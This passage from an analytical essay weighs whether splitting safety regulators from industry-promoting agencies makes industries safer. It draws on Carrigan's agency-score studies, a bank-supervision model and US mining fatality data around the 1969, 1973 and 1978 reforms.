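Campbell argued that another explanation invalidates a result only if it is plausible, not merely possible. He suggested checking weather records and seat-belt sales to see whether they could explain Connecticut's drop in deaths. Someone who credits new money for an improvement after a split should likewise have to show that the money arrived, that it paid for inspectors, and that accidents fell after they started work.

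A reversal would be especially informative. If precursor events fall after a split, rise after a merger and fall again after a second split, some other cause is unlikely to have followed the same timetable. The American offshore merger of 2026, which left the safety rules in force, is a chance to test whether precursor events rise after a merger. But a few years without a rise would not prove that the merger was harmless. Inspectors may keep the habits they learned in a separate agency, so the safety record might not get worse until they leave.

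## The case for keeping both jobs in one agency

If new rules and money explain why industries get safer after a disaster, splitting the regulator was at worst a waste of effort. Defenders of combined regulators argue that a split can also do harm. Leasing, permitting and safety work need the same data and the same engineers, so two agencies may be slower than one, duplicate each other's work and leave gaps between them. A regulator with no stake in an industry's output may also block projects that would do more good than harm.

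### The same data and the same engineers

Before a government leases a patch of seabed, its geologists estimate how much oil is there and how high the pressure is. A safety engineer needs the same pressure estimate to judge whether a company's well design will hold. If she works for the same agency as the geologists, she can ask them. Otherwise, she has to request the file or hire her own geologist, and someone has to remember to tell her if the estimate changes.

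Carrigan's Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), strengthened this argument by distinguishing an agency's goals from its tasks. Producing more oil and preventing blowouts are conflicting goals, but the tasks behind them can still complement each other. Economists had long argued that one person or agency should do complementary tasks, but researchers who studied goal ambiguity usually treated goals and tasks as the same thing. Carrigan's main example is the Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department created partly because two older agencies had failed to coordinate offshore leasing and safety.

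Banking offers one version of the argument. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates and also supervises banks. When Congress considered separating those jobs in 2010, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, testified that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to set interest rates and to decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that Fed officials had been on site at Lehman Brothers but had not stopped the bank from hiding its debts. Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chairman position to oversee it.

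Britain has tried both arrangements for bank supervision. The government moved it out of the Bank of England in 1997–98, mainly to reduce the risk that the central bank would go easy on weak banks. It moved supervision back in 2013, mainly because the Bank and the separate supervisor had not shared enough information during the financial crisis (Foarta and Sugaya 2017, *Unification versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions*).

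Foarta and Sugaya built a mathematical model to explain why a government might alternate between combining bank supervision with central banking and separating them. In the model, a supervisor works to prevent a banking crisis, and a central bank can pay for a rescue before anyone knows whether a crisis would have happened. The central bank gets an early but unreliable warning if both are in one institution, and no warning if they are separate.

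Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose a rescue costs £1 billion, a crisis costs £5 billion, and the warning is right 90% of the time. If the chance of a crisis is $p$, the expected cost of a single institution, in billions, is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) + 5 \times 0.1p = 0.1 + 1.3p$$

where the first two terms are the cost of rescues and the third is the cost of crises that the warning missed. A separate central bank with no warning does best never to intervene, so its expected cost is $5p$. If the chance of a crisis is 5%, the single institution costs £165 million and the separate ones £250 million.

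But about two-thirds of the single institution's rescues would be unnecessary, and nobody could tell which ones, so a lazy supervisor could go undetected. If supervisors slacked off and the chance of a crisis rose to 15%, the single institution would cost £295 million, more than separate institutions with diligent supervisors. The government would also take longer to discover that its supervisors were bad. Foarta and Sugaya conclude that a government should unify the institutions when the supervisor's reputation is poor, separate them while it is middling, and unify them again once it is good.

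In this model, neither the central bank nor the supervisor has a duty to help banks grow, so it can't show how much safety a combined regulator would give up for more output. It does show that sharing information has a downside even when neither agency is promoting the industry.

The more difficult it is for two agencies to share data, the more the coordination argument matters for safety. A law can require the leasing agency to hand over its geological files, and digital records make that easier than paper files did. Scarce engineers are a harder problem, because two agencies may compete for the few people who understand deep wells. But duplication may be useful in safety work, because a second geologist who estimates the pressure independently may catch the first one's mistake.

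### A regulator with no stake in output

Most defenders of combined regulators say that good management can control the conflict of interest. Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, sees the conflict as a reason to combine the two jobs. He argues that someone has to balance safety against the benefits of cheap electricity, and that if a government body does this, it must be responsible for both.

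Devanney cites the United States, France and Japan as evidence. American plants built under the Atomic Energy Commission in the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated. France built its reactors while its safety inspectors were inside the Ministry of Industry and the state power company more or less set its own standards. Japan built about 60 reactors, averaging less than four years each, while its regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for energy supply. All three countries later made their regulators independent, and Devanney writes that they "had it right the first time".

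Devanney also describes asking a group of Indonesian nuclear regulators to weigh the dangers of coal against those of nuclear power. One said coal's problems were not his concern, because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible. Devanney admired his honesty but thinks giving such an official the final say guarantees stagnation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator delays a reactor by a year for an improvement that cuts the chance of a disaster over the reactor's life from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a disaster would kill 10,000 people, the improvement saves half a life on average. If a coal plant runs for that year instead and its smoke kills 50 people, the delay causes a hundred times as many deaths as it prevents. But a regulator who answers only for nuclear accidents will consider the lives saved by the improvement and ignore the deaths from smoke.

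Devanney's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. One of his three examples of success is Japan, whose combined regulator oversaw the plant that melted down in 2011. He writes that the early American and French plants harmed no member of the public, but he doesn't make the same claim for Japan. By his own account, France had almost finished moving its electricity off fossil fuels before it set up a fully independent regulator in 2006. If France built little after that, the reason may be that it needed few new plants.

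Devanney's complaint also has answers other than keeping both jobs in one agency. Legislators could keep the safety regulator separate and instruct it to count the deaths that a delay would cause elsewhere. They could also let it advise in public and leave the final decision to ministers, which is close to what Biber calls "agency as lobbyist". Devanney himself would rather have companies pay fixed compensation for the harm they do, and leave the rest to the market, than have either kind of agency strike the balance.

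### How 144 American agencies scored

Carrigan tested whether agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse in practice. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Programme managers answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions, according to the Mercatus Center, and the questions on results counted for half the score.

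Carrigan used only the results score because he wanted to know whether programmes had met their goals, not whether they were well planned. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores for each agency, giving bigger programmes more weight. He classed an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. This category is broader than combined regulators, because the second job could be research or grants instead of promotion, and the regulation need not be about safety.

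| Kind of agency | Number | Average score for results (out of 100) | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulatory programmes only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The 38 mixed agencies averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and for how liberal or conservative experts thought it was, and 9.5 again when he compared agencies only with others in the same department. That is about a fifth of a typical mixed agency's score, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 17 points.

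This result supports separation, but the scores within mixed agencies don't suggest that promotion came at the expense of safety. If it had, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the other programmes there. They averaged 49.0, and the others 48.2. Mixed agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse than those that spent a smaller share. Mixing the two jobs therefore seems to go with poor performance in both, and a minister who wants more oil might have as much reason to split the agency as one who wants fewer accidents.

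However, the budget office scored each programme against its own goals, so an underfunded safety programme could still score well by setting modest goals and meeting them. Carrigan replies that the budget office had to approve changes to an agency's strategic goals and that agencies had to consult outsiders about them. These requirements make very easy goals less likely but don't rule them out.

Carrigan also checked whether mixing programmes of any kind lowers performance. He looked at agencies that combined each of six other types of programme, such as grants, loans and research, with something else. Only agencies whose own staff provided services directly to the public alongside other programmes did clearly worse, by 11 points. He concluded that regulation is unusually hard to mix with other work. That goes a little beyond his figures, because agencies that mixed loans with other programmes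 scored almost 8 points worse, and the estimate was just too imprecise to rule out chance.

### What the scores can't show

Carrigan compared different agencies over the same period, not the same agencies before and after a split. He acknowledges that legislators may give one agency several jobs because the jobs are closely linked, and that such jobs are hard to do well wherever they are placed. If so, mixed agencies would perform worse in his comparison even though splitting them would not help. He also reasoned that because governments tend to split agencies that perform badly, the remaining mixed agencies would look better than they should, so the real gap might be larger.

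The most important comparison for judging separation is between mixed agencies and agencies that only regulate, and Carrigan had only 11 of those. Their scores ranged from 40 to 93, so their average of 63.3 could easily be ten points off. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed the book Carrigan later made from the dissertation and put mixed agencies 32% below these regulators. The correct figure is 24%, since mixed agencies averaged 47.9, which is 15.4 points lower.

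All the scores also came from one administration, George W. Bush's, and an agency's politics made a large difference to them. In Carrigan's figures, moving from an agency about as liberal as the Department of Labor to one about as conservative as the Department of the Interior raised the score by about 11 points, more than the gap he was trying to explain. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites earlier studies that also found that liberal agencies and programmes fared worse. Carrigan adjusted for politics, but his measure often rated only whole departments, so mine safety inspectors got the same rating as everyone else in the Department of Labor.

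The evidence behind the scores was often weak. Heinrich (2012) examined what 95 health programmes had submitted to the budget office. Of the programmes that offered any evidence, most relied on internal, qualitative evidence, and about half did not compare themselves with similar programmes. Any random scoring errors that resulted would make a real gap harder to detect but would not create a false one. Errors that penalised mixed agencies in particular would be more serious, but Carrigan argues that they are unlikely because the budget office scored one programme at a time and had no obvious reason to care what else the agency did.

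For hazardous industries, the biggest limitation is that Carrigan did not compare the scores with accidents. The Cato Institute's reviewer adds that a regulator that efficiently destroyed an industry might score well. It might even have an excellent accident record, because there would be no production left to cause accidents.

### Confused staff explain only part of the gap

Carrigan also tested goal ambiguity, the usual explanation for why mixed agencies do worse. He used a government survey of federal employees that drew more than 200,000 replies in 2006 and again in 2008. On average, 29.1% of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities, compared with 32.3% in other agencies. Agencies where more staff strongly agreed also tended to score better on results.

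Goal ambiguity does not seem to be the whole explanation for the gap between mixed agencies and the rest. Allowing for these staff answers shrank the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, or by about 14%. When Carrigan measured staff answers in two other ways, the gap shrank by 19% and 9%. When he compared only agencies in the same department, staff answers explained almost nothing and the gap was still 9.5 points.

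One reason may be that the survey question doesn't measure the conflict that critics of combined regulators worry about. An offshore inspector could strongly agree that she knows how her work relates to the agency's goals and still face a conflict between safety and another of those goals, getting wells drilled. So Carrigan's test is stronger evidence against confusion as the main cause than against conflict.

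His later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), supports this reading. It found that agencies with more programmes struggle largely because they are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position are less certain about their agency's priorities, which helps explain why performance suffers. Having several jobs is much less of a problem when the jobs don't conflict in this way.

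This weakens the case for combined regulators, because a combined regulator does what Carrigan found most harmful. It helps an oil company to drill and also orders the same company to stop. An agency that regulates pesticides and also funds research on rivers may have no such conflict. The evidence closest to the question of promotion and safety therefore favours separating them, although it concerns how agencies perform rather than how many workers die.

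### When combining can still be better

Carrigan nevertheless thinks that a combined agency is sometimes the better choice, because splitting one has drawbacks too. The rating data can't show these drawbacks, since they don't show how a combined agency would have performed if split. He worked out the trade-off in a mathematical model, published as *Clarity or collaboration*. In the model, giving one agency two goals creates ambiguity, while dividing the goals between two agencies loses some of the coordination between their tasks, so the better arrangement depends on which loss is greater.

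A much simpler example than Carrigan's shows the trade-off. Suppose companies submit 100 dangerously flawed well plans a year. Engineers in a separate safety agency catch 80% of the flaws when they have the geological data and none when they don't, and the data reach them in time for 85% of the wells. They catch 68 flaws. Engineers in a combined agency always have the data, but pressure to issue permits lowers their success rate to 70%, so they catch 70. The combined agency does slightly better. If the data reached the separate engineers for 95% of wells, they would catch 76, and the split would be better. The break-even point is

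$$\frac{0.70}{0.80} = 87.5\%$$

Carrigan also finds that coordination matters more when ambiguity does more damage. In the example, if conflicting goals lowered the combined agency's success rate to 60%, keeping it together would be better only if the data reached the separate engineers for fewer than 75% of wells. An agency with badly conflicting goals is therefore worth keeping together only if separate agencies would find it very hard to coordinate its tasks.

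Ambiguity about an agency's priorities can also occasionally help. If an agency is wrong about which of its goals politicians value more, it will put its effort in the wrong place when it has clear priorities, but it may do less damage when it is less sure of them.

Carrigan argues that separating promotion and safety staff within one agency reduces the conflict between the two jobs but can also stop the groups from sharing what they know, which may have been the reason for combining them. An agency divided this way might coordinate no better than two separate ones.

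Carrigan assumes that officials try to do what politicians want, so the model leaves out capture. In a real combined regulator, the companies that deal with the leasing staff every day may also gain influence over the safety staff. If that happens often, the model understates the benefits of a split. The model also can't show how often combining is better in practice, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how many safety decisions go wrong because data arrived late.

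Governments keep creating combined regulators, but that may not mean these agencies work well. Carrigan offers two other explanations. Voters notice that politicians have promised a policy but rarely notice which agency has to carry it out, so politicians may assign jobs to agencies carelessly. Or, as the political scientist Terry Moe has argued, politicians may prefer a clumsy agency because it is easier to control.

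In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan spoke of the need to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster. That advice holds even if combined regulators are not good, as long as governments tend to split agencies without checking whether the tasks depend on each other.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views differ on five main points, and each industry is the best test of one of them.

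| Point in dispute | If separation makes industries safer | If new rules, money and fear do the work | If one agency does as well or better | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do deaths start to fall faster? | After the split | After the new law, inspectors or fines | Not because of the split | US mining, where a strict law came in 1969 and new agencies in 1973 and 1978 |
| Does a safety-only regulator refuse too much? | It refuses more, and the refusals prevent accidents | Refusals follow stricter rules, whoever applies them | It refuses more, and useful plants stay shut or unbuilt | Nuclear power in the United States after 1975 and Japan after 2012 |
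| Does moving safety to another ministry help? | Yes, because the promoting minister loses control of the inspectors | Only if better rules or more inspectors come with the move | Any gain may be lost through poorer coordination | The UK offshore industry after 1991, although new rules on safety cases came at about the same time |
| Do two agencies lose data, engineers and time? | Some, but the loss is worth it | It matters less than the rules they enforce | Yes, and a merger can recover them | The US offshore industry, split in 2011 and merged again in 2026 |
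| Does a written duty to promote weaken safety? | Yes, so removing it should help | Not noticeably | No, if managers handle the conflict well | US aviation, where Congress changed the wording in 1996 and kept the same agency |

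## US mining: a new law in 1969, a new regulator in 1973 and 1978

The government tightened US mining rules and moved the inspectors at different times, which makes it easier to see which change the death rate followed. Congress passed a strict safety law for coal mines in 1969. In 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement from the Bureau of Mines, which was also responsible for developing mineral resources, to a new agency, the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA). In March 1978 enforcement moved to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) in the Labor Department, and non-coal mines got strict rules at the same time.

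### Three reforms

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after five years in which more than 2,000 coal miners died each year. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, the Bureau could at first only do research and investigate. Its inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941. A 1952 act let them order miners out of dangerous areas, but it included no fines for breaking safety standards and exempted surface mines and mines with fewer than 15 workers. Metal and non-metal mines, which include quarries and gravel pits, had no federal safety law until 1966, and many of that law's standards were only advisory.

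In 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, and Congress responded with the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. MSHA's *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation* calls the act stricter than any earlier federal mining law. The act required four inspections a year at underground coal mines and two at surface mines, and a fine for every violation. The maximum fine was \$10,000, which was too little to deter big companies, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969*, part of an archive of industry warnings against past regulations.

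The Interior secretary created MESA in 1973 by administrative action, to avoid "any appearance of a conflict of interest" between enforcing safety and developing minerals. Congress passed no mine safety law that year, so the change was almost purely structural.

Explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26 people in March 1976. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 took effect on 9 March 1978, which Mining Monthly notes was two years to the day after the first blast. The act moved enforcement to the Labor Department, but it also extended the coal industry's inspection schedule and compulsory fines to all mines, made training compulsory and strengthened miners' rights. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*, inspectors now had to arrive without warning.

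### Deaths, inspections and fines

The death rates in this table are the death counts in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* and *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* divided by the number of miners. Each row covers four years, which smooths out some of the jumps that single disasters cause.

| Years | Regulator | Coal: deaths per 100,000 miners a year | Coal: inspections and penalties | Metal and non-metal: deaths per 100,000 miners a year | Metal and non-metal: inspections and penalties |
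|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–69 | Bureau of Mines | 175 | Yearly inspections underground; no fines for breaking safety standards | 73 | Yearly inspections underground; many standards advisory; no compulsory fines |
| 1970–73 | Bureau of Mines, then MESA from 1973 | 121 | Four inspections a year underground and two at surface mines; a fine for every violation | 81 (71 without the Sunshine mine fire) | No new law |
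| 1974–77 | MESA | 66 | No new law | 47 | No new law |
| 1978–81 | MSHA | 53 | Over 50,000 inspections and accident investigations and about 120,000 citations a year in 1978–80 | 37 | Inspections up from 22,000 in 1978 to over 53,000 in 1980; compulsory fines |
| 1982–85 | MSHA | 45 | About 110,000 citations in 1984 | 28 | About 20,000 citations in 1984 |

The inspection figures for 1978–80 come from *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration* (Marshall 1981), in which President Carter's labor secretary summarized his own department's work. MSHA's published series on inspections starts in 1984 and its series on fines in 1995, so it is hard to say how much enforcement changed when MESA took over.

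The death rates have flaws too. From 1973 the counts of miners include office workers, who face less danger, so later rates look a little better than they should. The recorded number of metal and non-metal miners is also suspiciously low for 1972, when it drops by more than a fifth before recovering the next year. This inflates the rate for 1970–73. The rates also don't account for how many hours each miner worked.

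### Coal deaths fell before the regulator moved

The coal death rate changed little in the years before the 1969 act, from 171 per 100,000 miners in 1960 to 159 in 1967. By 1972, the last full year before the Interior secretary created MESA, it had dropped to 96, which was 45% below the 1966–69 average. The Bureau of Mines, a combined regulator, enforced the law throughout that drop.

The Farmington explosion raised the average for 1966–69, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat afterwards anyway. But without the 78 deaths at Farmington, the average would still have been 161, and the 1972 rate was 40% below that.

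Fear after the Farmington explosion doesn't explain the timing of the falls well either. The rate was 152 in 1969, the first year after the explosion, and rose to 180 in 1970. The big falls came in 1971 and 1972, after the new law began to take effect at the end of March 1970.

Two statistical studies also credit the 1969 law. *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (Lewis-Beck and Alford, 1980) examined the coal laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969 using an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changed at a known date. It found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate. The 1941 result is surprising because that law let inspectors into mines but gave them no rules to enforce. The 1952 law did contain rules, yet deaths per miner rose by more than a third in the five years after it passed.

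Lewis-Beck and Alford suggested that a safety law's success depends on its provisions, enforcement, target population, goals, and "birth order". They didn't list the agency that employs the inspectors as a factor. All three laws they tested began under the Bureau of Mines, so differences between agencies can't explain why two worked better than the third.

*Fatality rates and regulatory policies in bituminous coal mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) separates underground from surface mines. Surface mines are safer, so the overall death rate can fall simply because more miners work above ground. In the eleven years before the 1969 act, the death rate changed little for underground miners and rose for surface miners. After the act it fell for both groups, so a shift towards surface mining can't fully explain the decline.

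Better technology also contributed. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists legislation as an important cause of the long fall in mining deaths, alongside roof bolts, better ventilation and materials that don't burn. But engineers improved these technologies gradually over decades, whereas the coal death rate nearly halved in about three years. A law can act faster by changing what people do underground, such as by keeping miners from going needlessly under an unsupported roof.

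People who favour separation could reply that the Bureau of Mines was a reluctant enforcer. During the debate over the 1969 law, an opponent of the bill cited two former directors of the Bureau. One had blamed accidents on human failure, and the other had reportedly said that new laws would not be expected to reduce the accident rate. These are second-hand remarks by people who had left the Bureau, but they suggest some of its leaders expected little from regulation.

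If so, the law seems to have worked despite them. One reason may be that Congress fixed the number of inspections and required a fine for every violation, which left the Bureau little choice. A conflict of interest does the most harm when officials decide for themselves how strict to be. The success of the 1969 act therefore doesn't show that a combined regulator would do as well under a vaguer law.

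### The split of 1973

The coal death rate kept falling after MESA took over, but more slowly. It fell by about 14% a year from 1969 to 1972 and by nearly 10% a year from 1972 to 1977. Most of the later fall came from a 46% increase in the number of miners, as deaths fell only 11%, from 156 in 1972 to 139 in 1977. If many of the new workers were at surface mines or in offices, the rate could have fallen without any mine becoming safer. But the slower fall doesn't mean that MESA was worse than the Bureau, because the easiest gains under a strict law come first.

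Metal and non-metal mines provide the best evidence in American mining that separation helped. Their death rate stayed between 68 and 74 per 100,000 every year from 1966 to 1971. It was 71 in 1973 and then dropped to 41 by 1976, although Congress had passed no new law for these mines. Counting office workers in the rate can't explain the drop, because the number of deaths also fell, from 175 to 113, while the number of miners rose.

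But MESA took over soon after the 1972 fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho, which killed 91 people and may have made mine managers more careful. Two details suggest that fear after the fire had some effect. Coal mining got the same new regulator on the same day but did not improve faster, as it should have if separation was the cause. The metal and non-metal rate also rose again to 47 in 1977 and 1978, as one would expect if managers were becoming less careful, though a rise of that size could also be due to chance.

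A defender of separation could reply that coal already had a strict law, so a more determined agency had less to add there than in metal mines, where rules were weak and inspectors had more discretion. That is plausible, and it would mean that separation helps most where the law is weak. Checking it would require knowing whether MESA inspected metal mines more often or more strictly than the Bureau had, which MSHA's published series can't show.

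### The comparison between coal and metal mines in 1978

The 1977 act allows a second comparison. It moved oversight of coal and metal mines to the Labor Department on the same day, but coal mines had been under strict rules for eight years and metal mines had not. If the move itself made mines safer, both groups should have improved. If inspections and fines made them safer, metal mines should have improved much more.

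Metal mines improved more than coal mines, at first sight by a wide margin. Between 1977 and 1981 their death rate fell 40%, from 47 to 28 per 100,000, while coal's rose slightly, from 59 to 61. Inspections of metal mines more than doubled over the same period. Weeks and Fox also found that death rates in both underground and surface bituminous coal mining rose just after the move to the Labor Department, from 1979 until mid-1982.

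However, the result depends on which years one compares. The average rate for 1978–81 was about 20% below the 1974–77 average for both coal and metal mines. Coal's average fell mainly because its rate had already been dropping before the move, while metal mines improved mostly towards the end of the period. Comparing 1982–85 with 1974–77 instead gives a fall of 31% for coal and 40% for metal mines, so the rate for metal mines fell by about 13% relative to coal's (0.60 / 0.69 ≈ 0.87).

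The extra improvement in metal mines is a rough estimate of the effect of the new rules and inspections, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. That assumption is shaky because their death rates had followed different trends before. Metal and non-metal mines also lost nearly a quarter of their workers in 1982, and if the most dangerous mines closed first, the death rate would have fallen even without better regulation.

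The comparison is weaker evidence about separation. All mines left the Interior Department's oversight, so we can't see what would have happened without the move. Coal comes closest to a test of the move alone, and its death rate hardly changed in the first few years. But the 1977 act also changed some coal rules, and the move may have had a benefit that something else cancelled out.

Weeks and Fox blamed the rise in coal deaths on looser regulation, which they thought unwarranted, and also linked it to a falling number of inspectors in the early 1980s. Looser regulation is a poor explanation for the rise in 1979 and 1980, though, since Marshall reported more than 50,000 coal inspections and investigations in each year from 1978 to 1980. Part of the rise probably reflects an unusually low death rate in 1978, 41 per 100,000 coal miners. If inspector cuts did matter later, the regulator's independence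 from the Interior Department did not protect its budget.

The move to the Labor Department might also have helped indirectly, if a department that represents workers was more eager to inspect metal mines than Interior would have been. But the 1977 act required four inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, and Interior would have had to meet the same requirement if Congress had left the inspectors there.

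### The dispute over the 1977 act

Ruffennach (2002), in *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?*, a Cato Institute paper, wrote that there was no reliable evidence that the 1977 act had made mines safer. He thought it had more likely slowed a long trend towards safer mines by replacing employees' vigilance with the government's, and he suggested repealing it. He also argued that companies already have a reason to invest in safety, because miners demand higher pay for dangerous work. Ruffennach is a lawyer who advises mining companies on regulation, so he has an interest in the answer.

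MSHA's usual defence, that mining deaths fell by 68%, from 272 in 1977 to 86 in 2000, is weak. The number of miners fell by a third over the same years, so deaths per miner fell by only about 53%, and some of that decline would have happened anyway.

The long-run figures partly support Ruffennach. Deaths per coal miner fell by about 2.2% a year between 1900 and 1977 and by about the same between 1977 and 2000, so the act doesn't seem to have changed the long trend in coal. Deaths in metal and non-metal mines fell by about 2.4% a year between 1931 and 1977 and by about 3.8% a year between 1977 and 2000. The act brought new inspections and fines to these mines, so the faster fall is the opposite of what we would expect from Ruffennach's argument, although the improvement had already sped up in 1973.

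His argument about wages also does not easily explain the 1960s, when miners could demand extra pay for dangerous work but the coal death rate barely changed for a decade. The incentive works only if miners know how dangerous each mine is and can easily find a job at another one.

The two sides disagree less about the effect of the 1969 law, which did not move inspectors to a new regulator. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, credits the law with a rapid 50% fall in the coal death rate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's sceptical *I'm Proud to Be a Coal Miner's Grandson* says the 1969 law may well have had an effect, but that the 1977 act seemed to have little.

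### What makes mines safer when the regulator stays the same

If separation were necessary for safety, large improvements without it should be rare. Researchers have studied fear after a disaster, inspections and fines, all of which can change while the regulator stays where it is.

Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied other underground mines in the same state after five disasters between 2000 and 2014 that each killed at least five people. In the second year after a disaster, deaths per hour worked at these mines were down by 83% and less severe accidents by 17%, while output per hour was down by 11%. MSHA had not inspected them more. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%, so companies may have been paying for more supervision.

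The drop in deaths is hard to measure precisely, because deaths are rare and the study had only five disasters. Still, the drop suggests that fear can make mines a good deal safer for a while without new rules or a new agency. Since both moves of the mining regulator followed disasters, some of any later improvement would probably have happened anyway. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also found that the lost output cost 2.7 times as much as the extra safety was worth, based on published estimates of the value of preventing a death or an injury. A regulator that kept mines that cautious permanently could be criticized for refusing too much.

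A single death had a smaller effect. Inspections at the mine where it happened rose by 23% in the second year, and less severe accidents fell by 14%, but severe accidents did not change significantly.

Older studies found that inspections save lives. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that the stronger inspectorate created by the 1969 act had lowered death and injury rates, while fines had a negligible effect. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, used data on 535 underground coal mines in 1973–75 and estimated that 25% more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13%. MESA was new in those years and still part of the Interior Department.

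Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, were much more pessimistic. They ran more than 200 versions of their analysis and found that MSHA's enforcement wasn't worth its cost even in the version most favourable to the agency. They calculated that moving a quarter of the enforcement budget to other programmes, such as screening for heart disease, could gain almost 700,000 years of life for miners.

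These results may conflict less than they seem to. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, point out that most earlier research measured how a company responds after an inspection. If companies also take care because they expect inspections, all mines become safer, and comparing recently inspected mines with the rest will miss most of the benefit.

To measure that expectation, the Gmeiners used two changes that MSHA made in 2007. In April it raised its fines sharply. In one published example, the fine for a violation rose from \$68 to \$586. In October it promised to complete every inspection the law required, which it had been failing to do. It moved inspectors to where they were needed and paid for nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in a year.

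Accidents began to fall after inspections increased, not when fines rose. They fell mainly at mines whose local office had increased its inspections most, often because it had gained staff. The Gmeiners estimate that accidents at those mines fell by about 40% at the surface, where inspections rose by about 40%, and by about 20% underground, where inspections rose by about 10%.

The simple averages are less impressive. At underground mines, accidents fell by about 9% where inspections had increased most and by about 12% elsewhere. The Gmeiners explain that accidents elsewhere were already falling, whereas accidents at the mines with the largest increases in inspections had been flat and then began to fall. That is a reasonable argument, but the result then depends on guessing correctly how the old trends would have continued. A mine collapse in Utah in August 2007, which killed nine people,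 may also have made companies more careful.

The study doesn't show that fines are useless. MSHA increased inspections when fines were already higher, so the two may have worked together, and a fine of \$586 may still be cheaper than fixing the problem. The Gmeiners also cite Li (2020), which found that coal mines became safer after the tightening of rules on the most serious violations, for which fines can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

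MSHA's yearly figures fit the idea that enforcement matters more than structure. The next table uses MSHA's fiscal-year data and shows deaths per 100,000 full-time workers (2,000 hours a year).

| Mines and fiscal year | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Inspection hours per mine | Citations and orders | Fines (\$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1984 | 47.2 | 114 | 109,664 | Not available |
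| Coal, 1989 | 45.9 | 128 | 108,093 | Not available |
| Coal, 2007 | 30.0 | 154 | 78,330 | 73.2 |
| Coal, 2009 | 15.9 | 236 | 105,439 | 99.6 |
| Coal, 2010 | 41.2 | 257 | 97,573 | 107.3 |
| Coal, 2025 | 8.5 | 224 | 35,016 | 29.1 |
| Metal and non-metal, 1984 | 37.4 | 19 | 19,875 | Not available |
| Metal and non-metal, 1989 | 23.3 | 22 | 50,450 | Not available |
| Metal and non-metal, 2007 | 14.6 | 17 | 58,535 | 25.6 |
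| Metal and non-metal, 2009 | 12.7 | 21 | 68,286 | 37.3 |
| Metal and non-metal, 2010 | 8.5 | 22 | 74,515 | 52.4 |
| Metal and non-metal, 2025 | 10.5 | 21 | 52,356 | 33.2 |

Between 1984 and 1989 MSHA's inspectors wrote two and a half times as many citations at metal and non-metal mines, and the death rate there fell by 38%. At coal mines, citations and the death rate both stayed about the same. MSHA regulated both groups throughout, so a change of agency can't explain the difference. But metal and non-metal mines may have become safer for reasons other than the extra citations.

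Reported injuries are a misleading measure of safety for those years. Between 1984 and 1989, the injury rate rose from 4.6 to 8.0 per 200,000 hours at metal and non-metal mines, and by about half at coal mines. Deaths did not rise, so the most likely reason is that companies were reporting more of their injuries.

One accident can distort the coal death rate for a whole year. In 2010, inspectors spent two-thirds more time at each coal mine than in 2007, but the Upper Big Branch explosion in West Virginia killed 29 people and pushed the death rate above its 2007 level. Mine safety enforcement had been outside the Interior Department since 1978.

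### Recent deaths and inspections

Inspection hours at coal mines fell 59%, from about 480,000 in fiscal 2012 to about 200,000 in fiscal 2025, mostly because more than half of the mines had closed. The time inspectors spent at each remaining mine fell by only about a tenth. Total hours at metal and non-metal mines also fell by roughly a tenth. MSHA's tables count hours, not inspectors, so they don't directly show how many inspectors it has lost.

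Mining deaths rose from 28 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026). Deaths at metal and non-metal mines rose from 18 to 25, while coal deaths fell from 10 to 8. With numbers this small, chance alone can easily produce a change of five from one year to the next.

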